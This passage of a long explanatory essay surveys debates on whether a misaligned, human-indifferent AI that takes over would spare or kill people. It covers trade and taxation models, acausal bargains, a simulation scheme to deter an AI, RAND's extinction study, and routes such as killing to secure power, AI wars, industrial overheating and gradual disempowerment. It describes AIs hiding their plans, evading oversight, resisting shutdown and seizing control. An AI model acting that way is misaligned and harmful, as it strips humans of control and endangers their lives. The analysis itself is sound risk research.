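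A long contest could also gradually eliminate concern for people, if AIs that used no resources on people kept outgrowing those that did. A commenter on *Shouldn’t we expect that ultimately the only thing selected for is mostly caring about long run power?* thought this depended on how soon AIs became patient, consistent planners. Such an AI could see that using resources on people now would weaken it. It could act just like its most ruthless rivals until the contest was over and still care about people afterward, but by then everyone might be dead.

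Finally, an AI might care enough to spare humans but never act on it. Greenblatt points out that people and organisations are very bad at acting on extremely small priorities unrelated to their other work. Humanity may be willing to spend $100 a year on almost anything, but somebody still has to notice the cause and organise the payment. He thinks an AI running a vast industrial expansion might be better placed to act on such priorities. The AI would also have to act early, because protecting Earth would affect where it built its first factories and how quickly they grew. If it waited until it had resources to spare, it might already have damaged Earth.

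## Whether trade would give an AI a reason to keep humans alive

An AI that cared nothing for people might still keep them alive if it got something in return. An AI that computes digits of pi, for example, might want goods that people make, or somebody else might pay it to spare them. A strictly indifferent AI lacks even slight concern for people, so trade is one of the few reasons it could have to keep them alive.

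### Hot dogs and buns

The usual case for trade rests on comparative advantage, a principle associated with the economist David Ricardo. Two countries can both gain by trading even if one is better at making everything. Yudkowsky illustrates this with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

| | Hours to make 10 hot dogs | Hours to make 15 buns | Total hours without trade | Total hours with trade |
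|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania. But in the time each country takes to make a hot dog, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns and Sylvania only 1.5. Both therefore gain if Sylvania sells hot dogs to Freedonia for two buns each. Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs and no buns, Freedonia makes 15 hot dogs and 60 buns, and Sylvania trades 15 hot dogs for 30 buns.

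If Freedonia became a thousand times faster at both tasks, making a hot dog would still mean making 2.25 fewer buns, so it would still gain from the trade. Some people therefore expect even a superintelligence to find humans worth trading with.

Yudkowsky accepts the arithmetic, but points out that it compares trade only with no trade, when Freedonia could also invade. When Europeans reached the Americas, the inhabitants' labour wasn't necessarily worth more to the Europeans than the land was. The arithmetic also depends on the assumption that the Sylvanians stay alive, however little they earn. After cars arrived, horses could end up in glue factories because their work wasn't always worth the cost of their hay.

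Both gaps appear because the example leaves out land. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plot grows enough food for one worker, who makes goods worth 10 a year to an AI. The same plot covered with machines would yield goods worth 50 a year. An AI that respected property would pay up to 50 a year in rent. A worker who owned the plot could rent it out and live well, but one who had to rent it could pay no more than 10, so would be outbid and go hungry. An AI that didn't respect property would take the plot without paying.

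In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares similarly expects an AI to stop trading with people once it can rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner, or into a machine that works without payment.

### Ants and bees

Grace (2023) argues in *We don't trade with ants* that ants could easily do enough work to cover the cost of their food. She is replying to people who doubt that an AI would trade with us, who often say that we don't trade with ants. A million ants eat about 2 kg of food a day, which costs roughly $3 if they accept sugar. From the speed at which meat ants strip a carcass, she estimates that a million ants could carry off 70 grams of crumbs a day, enough to clean the floor of a small cafeteria. Paying them $5 a day would probably cost less than hiring a human cleaner. Ants would have a bigger advantage inside pipes or on the outside of tall buildings.

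According to Grace, we don't hire ants because we can't communicate with them. Even telling them that we won't kill them if they leave the house would benefit both sides. An AI wouldn't face this obstacle because it could talk to us, and it could bargain with us without explaining its deepest ideas.

However, Grace notes that ants can do many things we can't, while AIs may eventually be able to do everything we can. An AI might even want to trade with ants for longer than with us. Ants would be worth hiring as cleaners largely because nobody can yet build a cheap robot that small, and an AI that could build one might have little use for ants or humans. Until then, people might keep some niche jobs, even after an AI had become very powerful.

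A species can be useful to a much stronger one, and that can keep it alive, without giving it anything like a trading partner's right to refuse. Farmers need bees as pollinators, but beekeepers also breed them, move their hives, take their honey and destroy sick colonies, all without the bees' agreement.

### Taxing people instead of robbing them

An AI strong enough to take whatever people make might still do better by leaving them some of it. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, models an AI that gives human welfare no weight. The AI wants to make paperclips, which require zinc, and people own the zinc. Thompson considers four situations.

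**People can punish theft.** The AI would rather steal zinc than buy it, but it would rather buy zinc than steal it and lose its electricity or computers as punishment. People will punish a theft only if they lose less by punishing it than by letting it pass. If they would lose 20 by punishing it and 50 by letting it pass, the threat is credible and the AI buys its zinc. If the figures are reversed, it steals. In both cases, people still have a government strong enough to restrain the AI.

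**People can flee to a rival.** In this case, the AI is too strong to punish, but equally strong AIs control the neighbouring areas. If it takes everything, people will permanently move some of their production elsewhere. The AI may therefore take only part of what they make, which Thompson calls skimming.

**People can't flee.** A single AI that rules everyone may tax people rather than take everything, because taking everything would leave them with less reason, and perhaps less ability, to make zinc in future. Thompson takes this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a ruler with lasting control of a country benefits from its prosperity.

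The same calculation covers both fleeing and taxation. Time passes in rounds, and four numbers determine the AI's choice:

- *S* is what it gets in the round when it takes everything;
- *s* is what it gets in each later round if it has done so;
- *T* is what it gets in every round if it only skims or taxes;
- δ, its discount factor, is the value it now places on one unit in the next round, and lies between 0 and 1.

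Thompson assumes that *S* is larger than *T*, and *T* larger than *s*. Taxing for ever is worth *T* + δ*T* + δ²*T* and so on, which adds up to *T*/(1 − δ). Taking everything is worth *S* now plus δ*s*/(1 − δ) later. Taxing is at least as good if:

*T*/(1 − δ) ≥ *S* + δ*s*/(1 − δ)

Multiplying by 1 − δ and rearranging gives:

δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

The right-hand side is what the AI gives up today by taxing instead of taking everything. The left-hand side is the discounted fall in its income from this round to the next if it takes everything. If *S* is 100, *T* is 40 and *s* is 10, the AI taxes when 90δ is at least 60, so δ must be at least 0.67. If δ is 0.9, taxing is worth 400 and taking everything is worth 190. If δ is 0.5, taxing is worth 80 and taking everything is worth 110.

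Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient enough, because software that can back itself up has no natural lifespan. He describes it as a rational autocrat that might limit its own powers, for example by fixing the tax rate in advance, if this led people to produce more.

Thompson acknowledges that the same logic applies to slavery. A patient owner would provide food, health care and education if these raised output enough, so people would survive but would not control their future.

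**The AI has only one chance to take anything**, so it has no stake in what people produce later. For this case, Thompson borrows from Peter Leeson's work on bandits in precolonial west central Africa. People can choose to make only as much zinc as they need, leaving hardly anything to steal. An AI that wants more has to pay in advance, and people then make the zinc they owe.

Suppose the zinc is worth *E* to the AI after it has paid, and the AI could get *I* by ignoring people and using its effort elsewhere. The AI pays if β*E* is at least *I*, where β is the factor by which it discounts the zinc's value because it has to wait. If *E* is 50 and *I* is 40, β must be at least 0.8. A less patient AI, with a lower β, ignores people, leaving them poor but alive.

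### When machines would produce more than people

These results depend on people remaining worth more to the AI than whatever could replace them. Thompson defends this assumption with comparative advantage. Even if the AI could make zinc better than people can, its thinking might be more useful for designing spacecraft, so it would leave zinc production to people.

But an AI that had got rid of people would still have their land, mines and sunlight, and could put machines there. The number *s* should therefore include what those machines would produce. If *s* is at least as large as *T*, taking everything gives the AI more in the current round and no less in any later one. It will then take everything, however patient it is. With *S* at 100 and *T* at 40, the result changes as follows:

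| Yield in later rounds after taking everything (*s*) | Patience needed for the AI to tax instead (δ) |
|---|---|
| 10 | At least 0.67 |
| 30 | At least 0.86 |
| 39 | At least 0.98 |
| 40 or more | No level is enough |

Payment in advance has the same weakness. People can threaten not to make any zinc, but they can't threaten to make their land disappear.

A rough calculation indicates how much a person would have to produce. A human body runs on about 100 watts. If crops turn 1 per cent of sunlight into food and solar panels turn 20 per cent into electricity, the land that feeds one person could instead supply machines with 2,000 watts. The tax on that person's work would have to be worth more to the AI than the best use of that electricity, minus the cost of the panels and machines. The tax might easily be worth that much while robots were clumsy and expensive, but it is hard to see how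 it would be once a superintelligence could build good robots cheaply.

The argument about spacecraft doesn't help much at that stage, because an AI wouldn't need to use its best thinking to mine zinc and could give the job to simpler programs.

Patience could also make things worse if replacing people took time. Suppose that after taking everything, the AI gets nothing for ten rounds while it builds machines, then gets 60 in every round after that.

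| Discount factor (δ) | Value of taxing for ever | Value of replacing people | Better choice for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 | 100 | Replace them |
| 0.9 | 400 | 288 | Tax them |
| 0.99 | 4,000 | 5,472 | Replace them |

Only the moderately patient AI keeps people. The impatient AI prefers the 100 it can take now, and the very patient one prefers the machines' output. The very patient AI might do even better by taxing people while it built its machines and then removing the people.

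Thompson warns that attempts to build short-sighted AIs may backfire, because a powerful AI with no interest in the future would take resources in especially harmful ways. He disagrees with Carlsmith and the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who suggest that such AIs would be less likely to seek power or resist shutdown. Greenblatt's view of impatience, mentioned earlier, is close to theirs.

These views are compatible, because Thompson asks what an AI would do once it was in charge, while the others ask whether it would try to take charge. Suppose making AIs short-sighted cut the chance of a takeover from 20 to 5 per cent, but raised the chance that a takeover would lead to ruin from 50 to 100 per cent. The overall chance of ruin would still fall, from 10 to 5 per cent.

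Thompson also considers a self-sufficient AI that wants nothing people own but harms them as a side effect, for instance through pollution. He argues that people could pay it to stop, and would be willing to pay more the worse the harm was. But they would need something to pay with. In Yudkowsky's comparison with Bernard Arnault, this is like trying to get the $77 by selling him a cookie. Arnault would pay that only if he wanted a cookie and couldn't get one for less elsewhere.

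An AI that could enclose the Sun would give up about 174,000 trillion watts by letting sunlight reach Earth, roughly 9,000 times as much power as humanity uses. To make up for that loss in trade, people would have to turn each watt they used into something worth roughly 9,000 watts to the AI.

### Contracts with AIs

Trade looks more promising before any AI can win a war outright. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that today's law puts humans and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does best by attacking, no matter what the other does, even though a fight would badly harm both. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, an earlier version of their article, says that a right not to be needlessly harmed, like the one some animals have, would do little to change this. Salib and Goldstein instead want AIs to be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. Many small,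 profitable deals would then give each side a reason to keep the peace. *Beyond Control*, a summary of their case, argues that a bare promise of peace would be too fragile because a slight shift in the balance of power could make either side attack.

Repeated trade should be more reliable than a promise, but it restrains an AI only while the AI values future deals more than defeating humans. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, a page of their online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would have no practical reason to keep its word, because nobody could punish it for breaking a promise. Trade is therefore best suited to AIs that still need people or could still lose to them.

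### Selling humans to aliens

Humans with nothing to offer might still survive if someone else gave the AI something in return for keeping them alive. An AI that spread through space might meet aliens who wanted humans alive, out of kindness or curiosity. Even a small chance of such a trade could be worth more to the AI than the little it would lose by sparing humans.

Soares told Christiano he found it plausible that an AI would save records of people's brains and sell them to aliens. But a buyer who accepted records would give the AI no reason to keep anyone's body alive. It could scan everyone, kill them and store the data until a buyer appeared. Soares also thinks that people who ask why an AI would kill us are usually imagining that it might leave us alone or trade with us directly, rather than sell records of us.

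### Bargains between agents that never meet

The other possible buyers would deal with the AI through acausal trade, in which two agents that can never communicate or affect each other still make a kind of bargain, because each can predict what the other would do. Suppose two people on separate islands can each, with little effort, do something the other would value highly. If each knows that the other will do it only for someone who would do the same in return, both have a reason to do it.

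Advocates apply this idea to distant parts of the universe and to other branches of reality. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, random microscopic events keep splitting the world into branches. People might control the future in one branch and lose it to an AI in another. The people who kept control could then devote some of their resources to the AI's goal, in return for the AI sparing the people in its own branch.

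Christiano thinks such arguments are quite strong when an AI would give up so little by sparing people. Humans care about their own survival, he wrote, and would trade away much more than a billionth of a universe for it. He also cited evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), the idea that if you cooperate with strangers' values, this is evidence that similar agents elsewhere are doing the same for yours. He thought this might be enough to make an AI care a tiny bit about anything that mattered a lot to an evolved civilisation. Soares replied that ECL had seemed like "mumbojumbo" whenever he tried to examine it closely.

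### An AI that doubts whether it has really won

David Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, turns this kind of bargain into a concrete plan:

1. A civilisation that has built AI safely simulates many societies on the verge of building it. The simulations are so convincing that a young AI can't tell them from reality.
2. If an AI takes over one of these simulated worlds, the civilisation watches what it does. The AI should leave people alive and free on Earth for at least a billion years. It should also rewrite its own code to guarantee this before it becomes clever enough to find out where it is.
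3. An AI that does so gets ten planets in the real universe. One that doesn't gets a server to run on, at best.

An AI that had really taken over would not know whether it was in such a simulation. It would lose one planet by sparing people if its world was real, and gain ten if it wasn't. If *p* is the probability that it is in one of these simulations, sparing people is worthwhile when 10*p* is more than 1 − *p*, so *p* must be above about 9 per cent. The AI could later discover that its world was real, but by then it would have bound itself not to harm anyone.

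Soares objected that the simulations add nothing to the trade. An AI that wants paperclips cares how many exist in reality, so what matters to it is the total amount it is offered, not how many simulated copies of it somebody runs. Matolcsi agreed about AIs that reason this way, but thought that the first AI to take over might not. Running a great many simulations would take few extra resources and might persuade an AI that was considering its own odds of being in one.

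Suppose the AI that Soares has in mind would use a share *c* of its resources to spare people, and successful worlds have *r* times the weight of failed ones. To give the AI a reason to spare people, the successful worlds must devote more than *c*/*r* of their own resources to its goal. A month's delay would lose the AI about one part in 60 billion of its resources.

| Weight of successful worlds compared with failed ones (*r*) | Share of their resources they would have to pay |
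|---|---|
| Equal | One part in 60 billion |
| A thousandth | One part in 60 million |
| A billionth | One part in 60 |
| 2⁻⁷⁵ | About 600 billion times everything they have |

Matolcsi thinks enough people care about their friends and families that humanity would set aside about one part in ten million. That would be enough to cover a month's delay if successful worlds had at least a six-thousandth of the weight of failed ones.

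### Seventy-five coin tosses

The last row of the table comes from Soares. He points out that someone who gives humanity a 20 per cent chance of success need not think that it succeeds in 20 per cent of branches. The problem may be so hard, or so easy, that nearly every branch ends the same way, and the 20 per cent reflects our ignorance about which way that is. If a doomed world would have needed 75 coin tosses to land the right way to succeed, the branches where humanity did succeed would have about one part in 4 × 10²² of the doomed world's weight. Even if they offered everything they owned, they would struggle to buy the doomed world a single star.

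Matolcsi answered that if the outcome were that close to fixed, Soares could hardly affect it through his work on AI safety and would do more good by buying malaria nets. Small random events determine who falls ill or which children are born, which in turn affects how much good research gets done. So if research matters at all, the gap between lucky and unlucky branches can't be that large.

The figure marks the point at which rescuers would no longer have enough resources to trade for a star, and Soares said he hadn't meant it as an estimate. He still guessed that saving a doomed world would take more than 75 lucky events if they started now, but thought 75 would very likely be enough if they had started 50 years ago, because events that early could change who was born. The rescuers would then be more like distant cousins than other versions of ourselves, and would have far more failed worlds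 to help.

Others in the discussion suggested a wider insurance pool, in which many alien civilisations agreed that those that succeeded would pay to save those that failed. Soares expected high premiums because failures would often be correlated across civilisations. Members might also prefer to simulate the people an AI killed instead of paying it to spare them. They would also face rival bids. For example, an AI that wanted staples might offer to make paperclips in its own world if the paperclip maker used Earth for staples.

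He also objected that rescuers couldn't tell which civilisations had really existed, so most of what they offered would go towards imaginary ones. Matolcsi persuaded him otherwise while they were negotiating a bet. Rescuers could look for real civilisations about to launch a dangerous AI. Even if rescuers invented their cases, an AI that couldn't tell whether it was in one should still accept the offer, because AIs as a whole would gain from it.

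Soares kept his broader view that all this amounts to a sale to local aliens. Aliens could openly buy the AI's creators for one star and give them a second star to live on, instead of using a simulation to secretly pay the AI two stars for leaving its creators one. He argued that people's fate would then depend heavily on what the buyers happened to want, so we should expect a weird future more than a nice one. But he conceded that the share of aliens who would pay because of a bargain rather than on a whim was larger than he had implied.

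### Whether anyone would pay, and whether the AI would listen

Matolcsi worries that once he is safe and rich, he will see no reason to give up ten planets for people in another world, so he wants to commit himself now. One critic compared this to a child vowing to spend all his money on comic books when he grows up, a vow the adult would ignore. Matolcsi replied that an adult probably would keep a solemn childhood promise to spend a hundred-millionth of his money on action figures. Another commenter noted that the AI wouldn't know whether humans would keep their promise either. If it thought there was an even chance that they would, the offer could still be worth accepting.

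They also disagreed about whether the plan is a threat. Soares argued that a sensible AI that cared only about its own experiences would ignore the plan, because giving in to threats invites more of them. Matolcsi says he is offering a reward, and that even an AI that refused would get a comfortable retirement on its server. His description fits an AI that wants paperclips, which would usually welcome the chance to earn ten planets. It is less convincing for an AI that mainly wants to survive, because in one version of the plan he would switch off most AIs that harmed people.

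The AI could also dismiss the idea. Matolcsi imagines one that refuses to give up a planet it can see for a reward from simulators it has never met, as many shrewd people would. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt thinks rewards from outsiders could be enough to save people even if only a tiny fraction of outsiders gave them. But he says the AI would have to care about at least one of these kinds of reward, and it isn't obvious that it would.

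Much would depend on exactly what the AI wanted. If the pi computer valued digits wherever they existed, a distant civilisation could compute some in exchange for what it wanted from the AI. If the AI valued only the digits on its own machines, it would gain nothing from a bargain with anyone in another branch of reality, although aliens who arrived with spare computers could still make a deal.

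## Ways an indifferent AI could still kill most or all people

An AI indifferent to people would cause their extinction only if something it did killed everyone. In 2025, Michael Vermeer and two colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, looked for ways this could happen, which Vermeer describes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered, and they tried to disprove it. They asked whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they didn't count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

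RAND's "On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence" examines nuclear war, engineered pandemics and deliberate heating of the planet. Nuclear war would probably leave survivors even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, because there are too few to hit everyone or to irradiate all the usable farmland.

The team could not rule out extinction by pandemic. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave about 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. To cause extinction, the AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.

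Factories can make greenhouse gases far more potent than carbon dioxide, and enough of these gases would leave nowhere on Earth habitable. Ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, because people could move towards the poles. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, the RAND report calls these gases a true extinction threat. The report says they could disprove its hypothesis that no describable scenario makes AI conclusively such a threat, though it was unclear what AI would contribute.

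Vermeer lists four things an AI would need:

1. the objective of causing extinction;
2. control of key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants;
3. the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing;
4. the ability to keep going without people to maintain it.

He thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report found that present systems could not cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to become much better at long-term planning, evading oversight and resisting shutdown, among other things. The fourth item on Vermeer's list depends on robots as well as intelligence.

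### Whether extinction requires intent

RAND's researchers concluded that extinction was implausible in all three scenarios unless somebody was trying to bring it about. An AI that is indifferent to humans could still try to, if killing everyone helped it achieve another goal. For example, if the AI that computes digits of pi could compute more of them with everyone dead, killing everyone could become one of its instrumental goals.

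The conclusion also covers only the three threats in the study. RAND thought nobody could overheat the planet unintentionally because they would have to hide the work from human observers, but an AI that had already taken over would not need to hide it.

The Existential Risk Observatory makes a related criticism in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). Conquerors rarely need to kill a whole population. In 1940, the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or roughly one in every 8,000 inhabitants. Including deaths from the rest of the invasion would still give a tiny share. Once an AI was in control, it could bring about extinction by any means and take as long as it liked.

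This is a good reply to the claim that killing everyone would be too difficult. It doesn't explain why an AI would want to, and the Observatory says only that extinction could follow "if desired". The Dutch example also suggests that an AI could win while leaving nearly everyone alive.

Detailed accounts of extinction are rare. The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* noted that researchers had described the paths from loss of control to catastrophe only "in broad strokes". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) suggests that writers describe extinction less often than milder outcomes because the scenarios involve many unknowns and because there may be few ways for extinction to happen. If the unknowns explain the shortage of scenarios, the shortage is weak evidence of safety.

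In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) sort scenarios by who intends the killing: states, other institutions, individuals, AIs or nobody. They use "omnicide" to mean the death of everyone or almost everyone, so not all of their scenarios end in extinction.

The routes that other writers propose differ in the same way:

| Route | Must the AI want people dead? | Likely toll | Effect of greater capability |
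|---|---|---|---|
| Killing to win or keep power | Yes, as a means | Many, perhaps all | Less likely once the AI is sure to win |
| Preventing a rival superintelligence | Yes, as a means | Everyone who might help build one | Makes both killing and guarding people easier |
| War between AIs | No | Many, perhaps all | Depends on how evenly matched they are |
| By-products of industry | No | All, if nothing limits the industry | More likely |
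| Gradual disempowerment | No | Many, perhaps all | More likely |

### Killing to win or keep power

People could seriously threaten an AI only slightly stronger than humanity by launching missiles, sabotaging its computers or building a competing AI. For this reason, a commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* thought that killing to make a takeover easier was by far the most plausible path to extinction. Christiano adds that a weak AI might threaten people to make them back down, and then carry out the threats.

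Greenblatt replied that human coups are surprisingly bloodless, and that avoiding bloodshed is often the best strategy for those seizing power. Other commenters answered that coup leaders want a population to rule and fear foreign sanctions, and that neither would restrain an AI. They are right about the first point, since an AI built to compute pi would have no interest in ruling people.

But Greenblatt also argues that mass killing could provoke a stronger response, and that the AI might do better by quietly building up control. He argues that in *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, killing most people early on would have put the AIs' plan at risk, and by the time they could do it safely, it hardly improved their chances. Sparing people could also help an AI keep human allies during the transition.

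He also asks how much an AI would gain by killing 90 per cent of people instead of 30 per cent. An indifferent AI would accept any number of deaths for even a small improvement in its odds. But finding the last scattered survivors takes effort, and if they couldn't threaten the AI, it would gain nothing from their deaths. So this route is more likely to end in a huge death toll than in extinction.

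The danger is greatest from an AI that is strong enough to attempt a takeover but too weak to be confident of winning. The danger also grows with the number of AIs that attempt a takeover, because only one of them needs to be in a position where mass deaths would benefit it.

### Preventing a rival superintelligence

Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that people would remain a danger to a superintelligence even after losing to it. They could not defeat it themselves, but they could build a second one that might. The first would then have to protect everything it built against whatever people created next, or watch them closely enough to stop every attempt. Soares thinks it would be easier for the AI to take people apart for materials.

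Christiano replied that a strong AI could make itself almost perfectly safe from people for much less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter pointed out that it could assign several superintelligent guards to each person, using the same robots and software it used everywhere else. If each person's guards needed ten times as much power as a human body, guarding eight billion people would take about one part in 50 trillion of the Sun's output.

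An indifferent AI would kill people if killing them took even slightly less effort than guarding them, whereas an AI that cared slightly about people might well accept the extra effort.

Instead of killing everyone, an indifferent AI could destroy the advanced computers and chip factories, then stop anyone from rebuilding them. People without industry could not build a superintelligence for a very long time, and a few sensors might be enough to watch survivors in a remote valley. Soares gives a reason to remove people's ability to build AIs, but killing everyone would be the best way to do that only if it took less effort than disarming and watching the survivors.

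### War between AIs

Christiano considers conflict between AIs the danger most likely to kill humanity after a takeover. In a war between equally matched AIs, even a few days' delay could decide who wins.

An AI that pauses briefly to protect people could lose a war to one that doesn't, according to a standard model of combat called Lanchester's square law. The model applies when every unit can fire at any enemy unit, and it treats each side's strength as proportional to the square of its numbers. Suppose two AIs have equally good robot armies that double every week, and one stops building for three days to move people out of danger. Its rival's army is then about 1.35 times as large. If they fight to the end, the rival destroys the smaller army and still has about two-thirds of its own.

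Two AIs fighting each other could kill people without either wanting them dead. Each might seize farmland and power stations to keep the other from using them, or they might fight in places where people live. An AI that cared slightly about people could do the same, since even a short pause might mean losing everything.

The number of deaths would depend on how long the war lasted and how badly it damaged the planet. People who lived far from anything useful to the AIs might survive, and the winner could then decide what to do with them. More capable AIs would have deadlier weapons, but they might also be better at making deals and checking that the other side kept them. Such a war would not happen if Soares is right that one AI would quickly gain a decisive advantage.

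AIs could also kill most people while fighting on behalf of humans. In one of Critch and Tsimerman's scenarios, rival governments give drone fleets fixed rules for when to retaliate. Each retaliation triggers a larger one, until the war has killed almost everyone. The governments had only wanted to defend their borders.

### Industry that makes the planet uninhabitable

People could also die because an AI's industry changed the conditions they live in. A rough calculation shows how heat alone could do it. Earth absorbs about 122,000 trillion watts of sunlight. Suppose AIs ran their industry on nuclear fusion and doubled it every month from humanity's present 12 trillion watts:

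- After 10 months, it would give off about 12,000 trillion watts of heat, a tenth of what Earth absorbs from the Sun. If industry then stopped growing, the average surface temperature would eventually rise by about 7°C.
- After 13 months, it would give off about 98,000 trillion watts, and the eventual rise would be about 46°C.

(The heat a body radiates is proportional to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. The calculation ignores changes in clouds, ice and water vapour.)

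In the second case, the AI would overheat the planet without needing special gases, secrecy or any wish to kill. This is an exception to RAND's conclusion about intent, but only if nobody could stop the AI. The AI would have a reason to limit the heat, because computers need cooling. But computers can work at temperatures that would kill people, and the AI could build cooling systems only for its machines.

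Greater capability makes an indifferent AI more likely to kill people by this route, because it can expand further and faster. It also makes shelters or a move into space easier for an AI that cares slightly about people. Greenblatt notes that only some of the AIs would need to want rapid growth for this to happen, unless the others fought them or reached an agreement with them. Even AIs with no interest in growth might kill people as a side effect of something else.

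### Whether people would resist

People would notice if the oceans began to heat up, and they would fight back. If they won early, relatively few might die. If they were losing but remained dangerous, the AI would have a reason to kill them deliberately, even if it hadn't planned to. On this argument, a takeover would probably kill either a small share of humanity or nearly everyone. Industry could kill billions by accident and leave billions more alive only if the AI disarmed people almost at once, and cared enough about them to avoid a massacre while taking power but not enough to prevent the later deaths.

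Defences also tend to fail suddenly. Hospitals, power grids and armies can limit the damage until something overwhelms them, and then deaths rise sharply. If a disaster's death toll doubled every day, it would go from 1 per cent of humanity to everyone in less than a week. The final toll would end up between those figures only if something stopped the disaster during that week.

This argument is most convincing when people can see the danger coming and can still act. It is weaker against a very capable AI, which could disarm and guard people, or frighten them into surrendering, as the bombing of Rotterdam frightened the Dutch. Intermediate death tolls are also possible if an attack fails or if some people are better protected than others. In RAND's nuclear scenario, for example, a vast number of people die but many survive.

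An AI that killed most people for its own purposes might cause extinction without hunting down the rest. RAND's researchers thought the risk of extinction could be high even if enough people survived to rebuild the population, because the survivors would be much more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

### Why an AI that needs workers would wait

An AI that killed most people today would probably destroy itself. RAND's researchers thought the infrastructure it depends on would almost certainly shut down, because nobody would be left to run it.

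Suppose the pi computer produces a million digits a day, could run for 100 days without human help and expects robots to be able to replace its human workers in five years. If it killed everyone now, it would produce 100 million more digits and then stop. It would produce that many in the first 100 days anyway if it waited. Even if people had a 10 per cent chance of shutting it down each year, it would have a 59 per cent chance of lasting until it no longer needed them. After that it could go on computing for millions of years, so it has a strong reason to wait.

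An AI that needs human labour has a reason not to kill people yet, but it could still take power in the meantime and make them keep working. Its need for labour would protect only the people who kept its machines running and those who supported them. That is a very large number of people in today's economy, but it would fall as robots took over more jobs.

Critch and Tsimerman describe such a delay. Two AIs take over with the help of a minority of humans and win a global war. They keep the survivors comfortable and entertained while secretly building enough robots to run an economy without humans. Then they use living things, including people, as fuel and building material. Critch and Tsimerman class this as killing with intent, but the AIs want the materials rather than the deaths, as in Yudkowsky's remark about atoms.

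If an AI took power and treated people well at first, that would be weak evidence of how it would treat them later, because it might still need human workers. Continued good treatment after it could manage without them would be better evidence.

### Losing the means of life without a takeover

AI could also make people unnecessary without seizing power. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) includes both sudden takeovers and gradual handovers of control under the "extinction doctrine".

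*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of the gradual route. It argues that economies and governments serve people because people deliberately influence them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because both need people as workers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers. For example, labour earns about 60 per cent of US national income, and companies compete for that money by selling people what they want.

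If AIs did nearly all the work, much of this would weaken at once. Companies that insisted on human workers and managers would lose to those that didn't. Governments that taxed AI profits would depend less on their citizens, as some oil-rich states already do. An automated police force would not refuse to fire on a crowd. People might ask the state to support them, but that would leave them reliant on a government that no longer needed them.

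In the milder version, people stay rich but lose their influence. In the more extreme one, which Kulveit and colleagues call absolute disempowerment, people can't afford necessities because AIs outbid them for land and energy, or because businesses stop maintaining the supply chains that people need. If people's incomes grew by 3 per cent a year while food prices grew by 10 per cent, after 30 years they could buy only about a seventh as much food, even though their incomes had more than doubled. Critch and Tsimerman's unintentional scenario ends this way, with solar panels replacing crops because they are more profitable, pollution that doesn't affect machines building up, and most of the remaining people starving.

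In this account, the system as a whole could stop feeding people even if every AI did what its owner asked and none sought power. Kulveit and colleagues consider extinction plausible, but their argument supports a loss of human influence better than it supports the death of everyone. People who owned land could grow their own food, and a small tax in a vastly richer economy could feed everyone. Extinction would require property rights and public assistance to fail nearly everywhere, and the survivors to have no way of living outside the machine economy.

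Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects to accounts in which people drift into disaster without meaningful opposition. He thinks these accounts include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it, such as protest movements or a change in public attitudes. He expects serious social conflict, perhaps even before the most advanced AI arrives.

In discussing resistance, Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, and that governments with advanced AI might be able to predict and suppress unrest. Resistance would therefore be much more likely to succeed if it began early. A general strike, for example, could stop the economy only while it still ran on human labour.

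## Estimates of how likely extinction is if AI takes over

Several people have put numbers on how often these routes would end in everyone's death. Their figures are hard to compare because they answer different questions:

- How likely are misaligned AIs to take over?
- If they do, how likely is everyone to die?
- If they do, what share of people would die on average?

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an AI takeover is 20 per cent. If one happens, there is a 50 per cent chance that everyone dies, and otherwise a fifth of people die. The overall chance of extinction is then 10 per cent. The expected share of people killed is 60 per cent if there is a takeover and 12 per cent overall. Someone with these beliefs could honestly answer 10, 12, 20, 50 or 60 per cent when asked how great the danger is.

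People who quote a "p(doom)", their probability of disaster, seldom specify what they count as disaster. Axios notes that some mean literal extinction and others something broader. TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* reports that Christiano gave two figures in a single podcast interview: about a 50/50 chance of "doom" soon after AI reaches human level, and a 10 to 20 per cent chance of an AI takeover, in which many or most humans would die.

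Christiano guessed that there was a 46 per cent chance of humanity irreversibly ruining its future within ten years of building powerful AI. That was made up of 22 per cent for AI takeover, 9 per cent for extinction by other means, such as a more destructive war, and 15 per cent for other permanent mistakes, such as a lasting dystopia. He put the chance that most people die because of a takeover at 11 per cent, half the chance of a takeover.

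### Greenblatt's estimate, step by step

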